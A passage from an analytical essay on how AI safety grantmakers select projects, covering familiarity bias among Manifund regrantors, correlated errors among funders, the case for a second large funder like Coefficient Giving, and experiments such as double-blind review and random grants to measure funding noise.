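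References have a similar effect in programs that anyone can enter. *What's wrong with grantmaking* discusses several criteria, including how strongly an applicant's former colleagues endorse them. This is a sensible criterion for someone who wants six months' salary and has no publications, but it is easier to meet for applicants who have already worked with people the grantmaker trusts.

The reasons that Manifund's regrantors gave are full of such connections, and some regrantors disclosed them:

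- Ethan Perez gave $100,000 to Forethought and wrote that its work had been among the biggest influences on his own safety research.
- Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and mentioned that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects.
- Joel Becker gave $150,000 to a young research group in Sydney and described his opinion as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues".

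Each of these grants may have been excellent. Someone who has used a group's research knows more about it than a stranger who reads its application for half an hour. But the comments show that an applicant's social network can determine whether funders learn about the work. NIH reviewers read the applications they are assigned, so the NIH results probably understate how much familiarity matters where funders also choose whom to consider.

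There are counterexamples. Through its open call, UK AISI funded a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of rules and incentives to alignment. They came from outside the alignment community, but they already had academic standing as senior professors at famous universities. An applicant without standing in either alignment or academia would be a fairer test.

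Familiar people therefore probably have an advantage in getting considered, and some funders' published procedures guarantee it. It is less certain that they also get better scores for equally good work, and nobody knows whether either advantage reduces the quality of what funders support. Li's finding that reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed their bias may not apply, because alignment proposals are often for work that nobody has begun.

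The case that grantmakers favor certain schools of thought is weaker than the case that they favor certain people. A grantmaker may think an agenda is hopeless but still respect someone who works on it, and grant records alone cannot show which opinion decided the outcome.

### Do funders share errors?

The studies of grant review suggest that factors such as panel discussion and reliance on the same cues could cause shared errors, but they don't measure how strongly separate funders' errors correlate.

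In alignment funding, it is easy to see how opinions spread. Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes a job that includes talking to other grantmakers, building relationships with other funders and writing memos that shape how the field thinks about strategy. Manifund advertises this kind of influence as a benefit of its program. It believes early public comments by two regrantors helped Timaeus, a research organisation, raise more money from SFF.

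One funder's rejection can also lead to another's. The organiser of another small grants program has described reviewers who reasoned that a talented applicant must also have applied to a larger and more suitable funder. If that funder had said no, they took this as strong evidence against the applicant and recommended rejection even when everything else looked excellent. This reasoning would be sound if the larger funder had found a real flaw, but if it had rejected the applicant by chance, the reviewers would be repeating its mistake.

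However, Manifund advised its regrantors to look for projects that the largest funder could not or would not support. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* points out that Open Philanthropy might turn down a good opportunity because of the risk to its reputation, lack information about it, or misjudge it. Some regrantors evidently followed this advice. Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship that he thought the existing system had missed, and Mangla noted that Lightcone had trouble getting money from "the usual suspects". Coefficient itself has told outside donors that it can usually direct them to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, its main funder.

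So smaller funders do not simply copy the largest one, and some of its rejections are not based on merit. This makes funding decisions less correlated, but it doesn't necessarily make the funders' judgments more independent. A regrantor may fund work that Coefficient avoids for reputational reasons, while agreeing with Coefficient about every research agenda. Two evaluators may also fund different projects only because each wants to avoid duplicating the other's grants.

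Shared errors would also last longer in alignment than in a field with quick results. When a drug fails in a trial, for example, its supporters have to explain why.

There is strong evidence that alignment funders rely on shared information. It is reasonable to infer that they also share errors, because people who rely on the same information will repeat any mistakes in it, but nobody knows how strongly the funders' errors correlate.

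### Other reasons why some agendas get more money

Money can be concentrated on a few agendas even if reviewers treat every proposal fairly, for example because good applicants are scarce. Coefficient's staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that there are still many critical gaps for which they have received no good applications. They were therefore putting more effort into headhunting, and closed an open call to make time for it. Lack of money was not the obstacle, since they expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026.

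This explanation is credible, but the funder's own choices affect who applies and what they propose. If grantmakers pitch an agenda to researchers, more people will apply to work on it. If researchers think a funder dislikes an agenda, they may learn other skills or write safer proposals. A few years later the favored agenda will have more good applicants, and a funder that supports each agenda in proportion to its good applicants will seem fair.

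The funders may also be right. Some agendas probably are more promising than others, and we should expect experienced people with good judgment to mostly agree on which. A shortage of grants for an agenda is evidence of error only if its proposals were as good as those that were funded.

Urgency could have the same effect. Suppose one agenda would produce 100 units of benefit but take fifteen years, and another would produce 30 units within two. A funder who sees only a 20 per cent chance that the slower work will finish before it is needed should value it at 20 units and choose the faster agenda. A funder who puts that chance at 40 per cent should value it at 40 and choose the slower one, even if both funders agree about the quality of the two research plans. Many people in the field expect very capable AI soon, so a preference for work on existing systems may come from a forecast rather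 than a dislike of theory. But if the forecast is wrong, all the funders who rely on it will make the same mistake.

These explanations lead to different remedies. Training and recruitment would help with a shortage of applicants, and a funder that doubted its own forecast could reserve some money for slower work, but blind review would fix neither problem.

### Would another large funder help?

In 2026 the head of an advisory firm for major donors wrote that he would rather see two funders like Coefficient Giving, each of its current size, than one Coefficient twice as big. He urged people who expect to become rich from AI companies to build up other grantmakers. He thinks the number of funders in a field matters less than whether another could step in if a grantee's main funder withdrew, and that many of Coefficient's grantees have no funder who could do so.

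He argued that this dependence makes one program officer's blind spots decisive and exposes a whole field to any scandal or financial loss at a single organisation. He also argued that it changes how grantees behave, and said he had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. This is first-hand testimony about self-censorship that studies of review scores cannot detect. But he works with charities in several causes and did not say that these meetings concerned alignment. Considering a major funder's views is also ordinary prudence, and Coefficient's preferences may sometimes improve the plan. He acknowledged that he stands to gain if donors spread their money, because he runs a small fund and sells advice to donors.

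His preference for two funders depends on how differently they would judge projects. Suppose there are 100 equally good projects and Coefficient backs the 20 it likes best. If it doubled in size, it might back 40. A second, fully independent funder would also choose 20, but on average Coefficient would already be backing four of these, so the two would support only 36. Splitting the money would therefore support fewer projects on average, but it would give a chance to those that Coefficient likes least.

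The next table shows the chance that the second funder would back a project that Coefficient ranks in the bottom half, assuming that opinions follow a normal distribution. A single funder of twice the size would back none of these projects, since it would fund only the top 40.

| Correlation between the two funders' opinions | Chance of support from the second funder |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
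| 0.8 | 2% |

The adviser himself acknowledged that most of the benefit would disappear if the new funder hired people with the same background who consulted the same experts. He answered that there are plenty of capable people outside effective altruism, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. Former aid workers could bring different habits to evaluating charities, but few could judge a technical alignment proposal without help. Researchers from neighbouring fields seem a better source of independent opinions on alignment.

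He also conceded that new grantmakers would at first choose less well than experienced ones, that the organisations would compete for scarce staff, and that two funders might accidentally pay for the same thing. More funders would also give harmful projects more chances to find a backer (the unilateralist's curse). He replied that there would probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, which could consult each other, whereas a single dominant funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Consulting each other is reasonable when a project could do damage, but if the funders did so about every project, their opinions would become more alike, with the losses shown in the table.

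There is a practical argument for new organisations even if reviewers make no errors. The adviser doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving each year, so very large new donations to Coefficient might wait years to be granted. Giving that money through a second funder, even a less skilled one, could then do more good than leaving it unspent. How much money will arrive is uncertain. When Chen asked people in the field how likely leading AI companies were to lose most of their value within two years, one cited Claude's estimate of 10 per cent and said they would have guessed higher.

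### Records that would decide the matter

A funder could measure noise by having two people read each proposal without seeing each other's opinion. With 200 proposals and a true single-reviewer ICC of 0.3, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.13. With 50 proposals, the margin would be about 0.25, too wide to tell poor agreement from fairly good agreement. At an hour per reading, 200 proposals would take 400 hours. The experiment on the nine Open Philanthropy grants took between 2.6 and 4.9 hours per grant in total, with five or six participants, so the time required is not prohibitive for a field that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

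The funder could use the same exercise to test whether reviewers favor particular schools of thought, by sending each proposal to some reviewers who accept its agenda's starting assumption and some who reject it. Reviewers would separately score the agenda and how good the project would be if the assumption were true. If the two groups disagreed about the agenda but ranked its projects in the same order, the choice of reviewers would affect how much money the agenda gets, but not which of its projects win. Removing applicants' names from a random half of the proposals would show how much familiarity with the applicants adds to scores, at least where reviewers cannot guess who wrote the proposals.

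Funders should also publish scores and success rates by agenda, because lists of grants can mislead. If 100 interpretability proposals and 10 agent foundations proposals each have a success rate of 20 per cent, the list will contain 20 interpretability grants and two in agent foundations, and the imbalance will come entirely from who applied. If those two grants came from 40 agent foundations proposals, the success rate would be 5 per cent, and it would be worth checking whether the proposals had received lower scores for rigor or only for the importance of the agenda. Funders that seek out grantees would have to record whom they considered and decided not to contact.

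Rejected projects are the hardest to study. In *The grant decision boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund described grants that it had narrowly rejected or accepted, but fictionalised them to protect the applicants. Donors could see roughly what more money would fund, but nobody could use the examples to find out what happened to the rejected applicants. Funders could ask applicants for permission to contact them privately two years later, and record who found other funding, who continued without it and what they produced.

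Even this would miss ideas that every funder rejected and the applicants then dropped. To learn about those, someone would have to fund a few at random, after screening out any that might be dangerous. Twenty grants of $30,000 would cost $600,000, about 0.15 per cent of what Coefficient's two main funds for this work gave in 2025. If one in ten of the rejected projects were excellent, a sample of twenty would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them.
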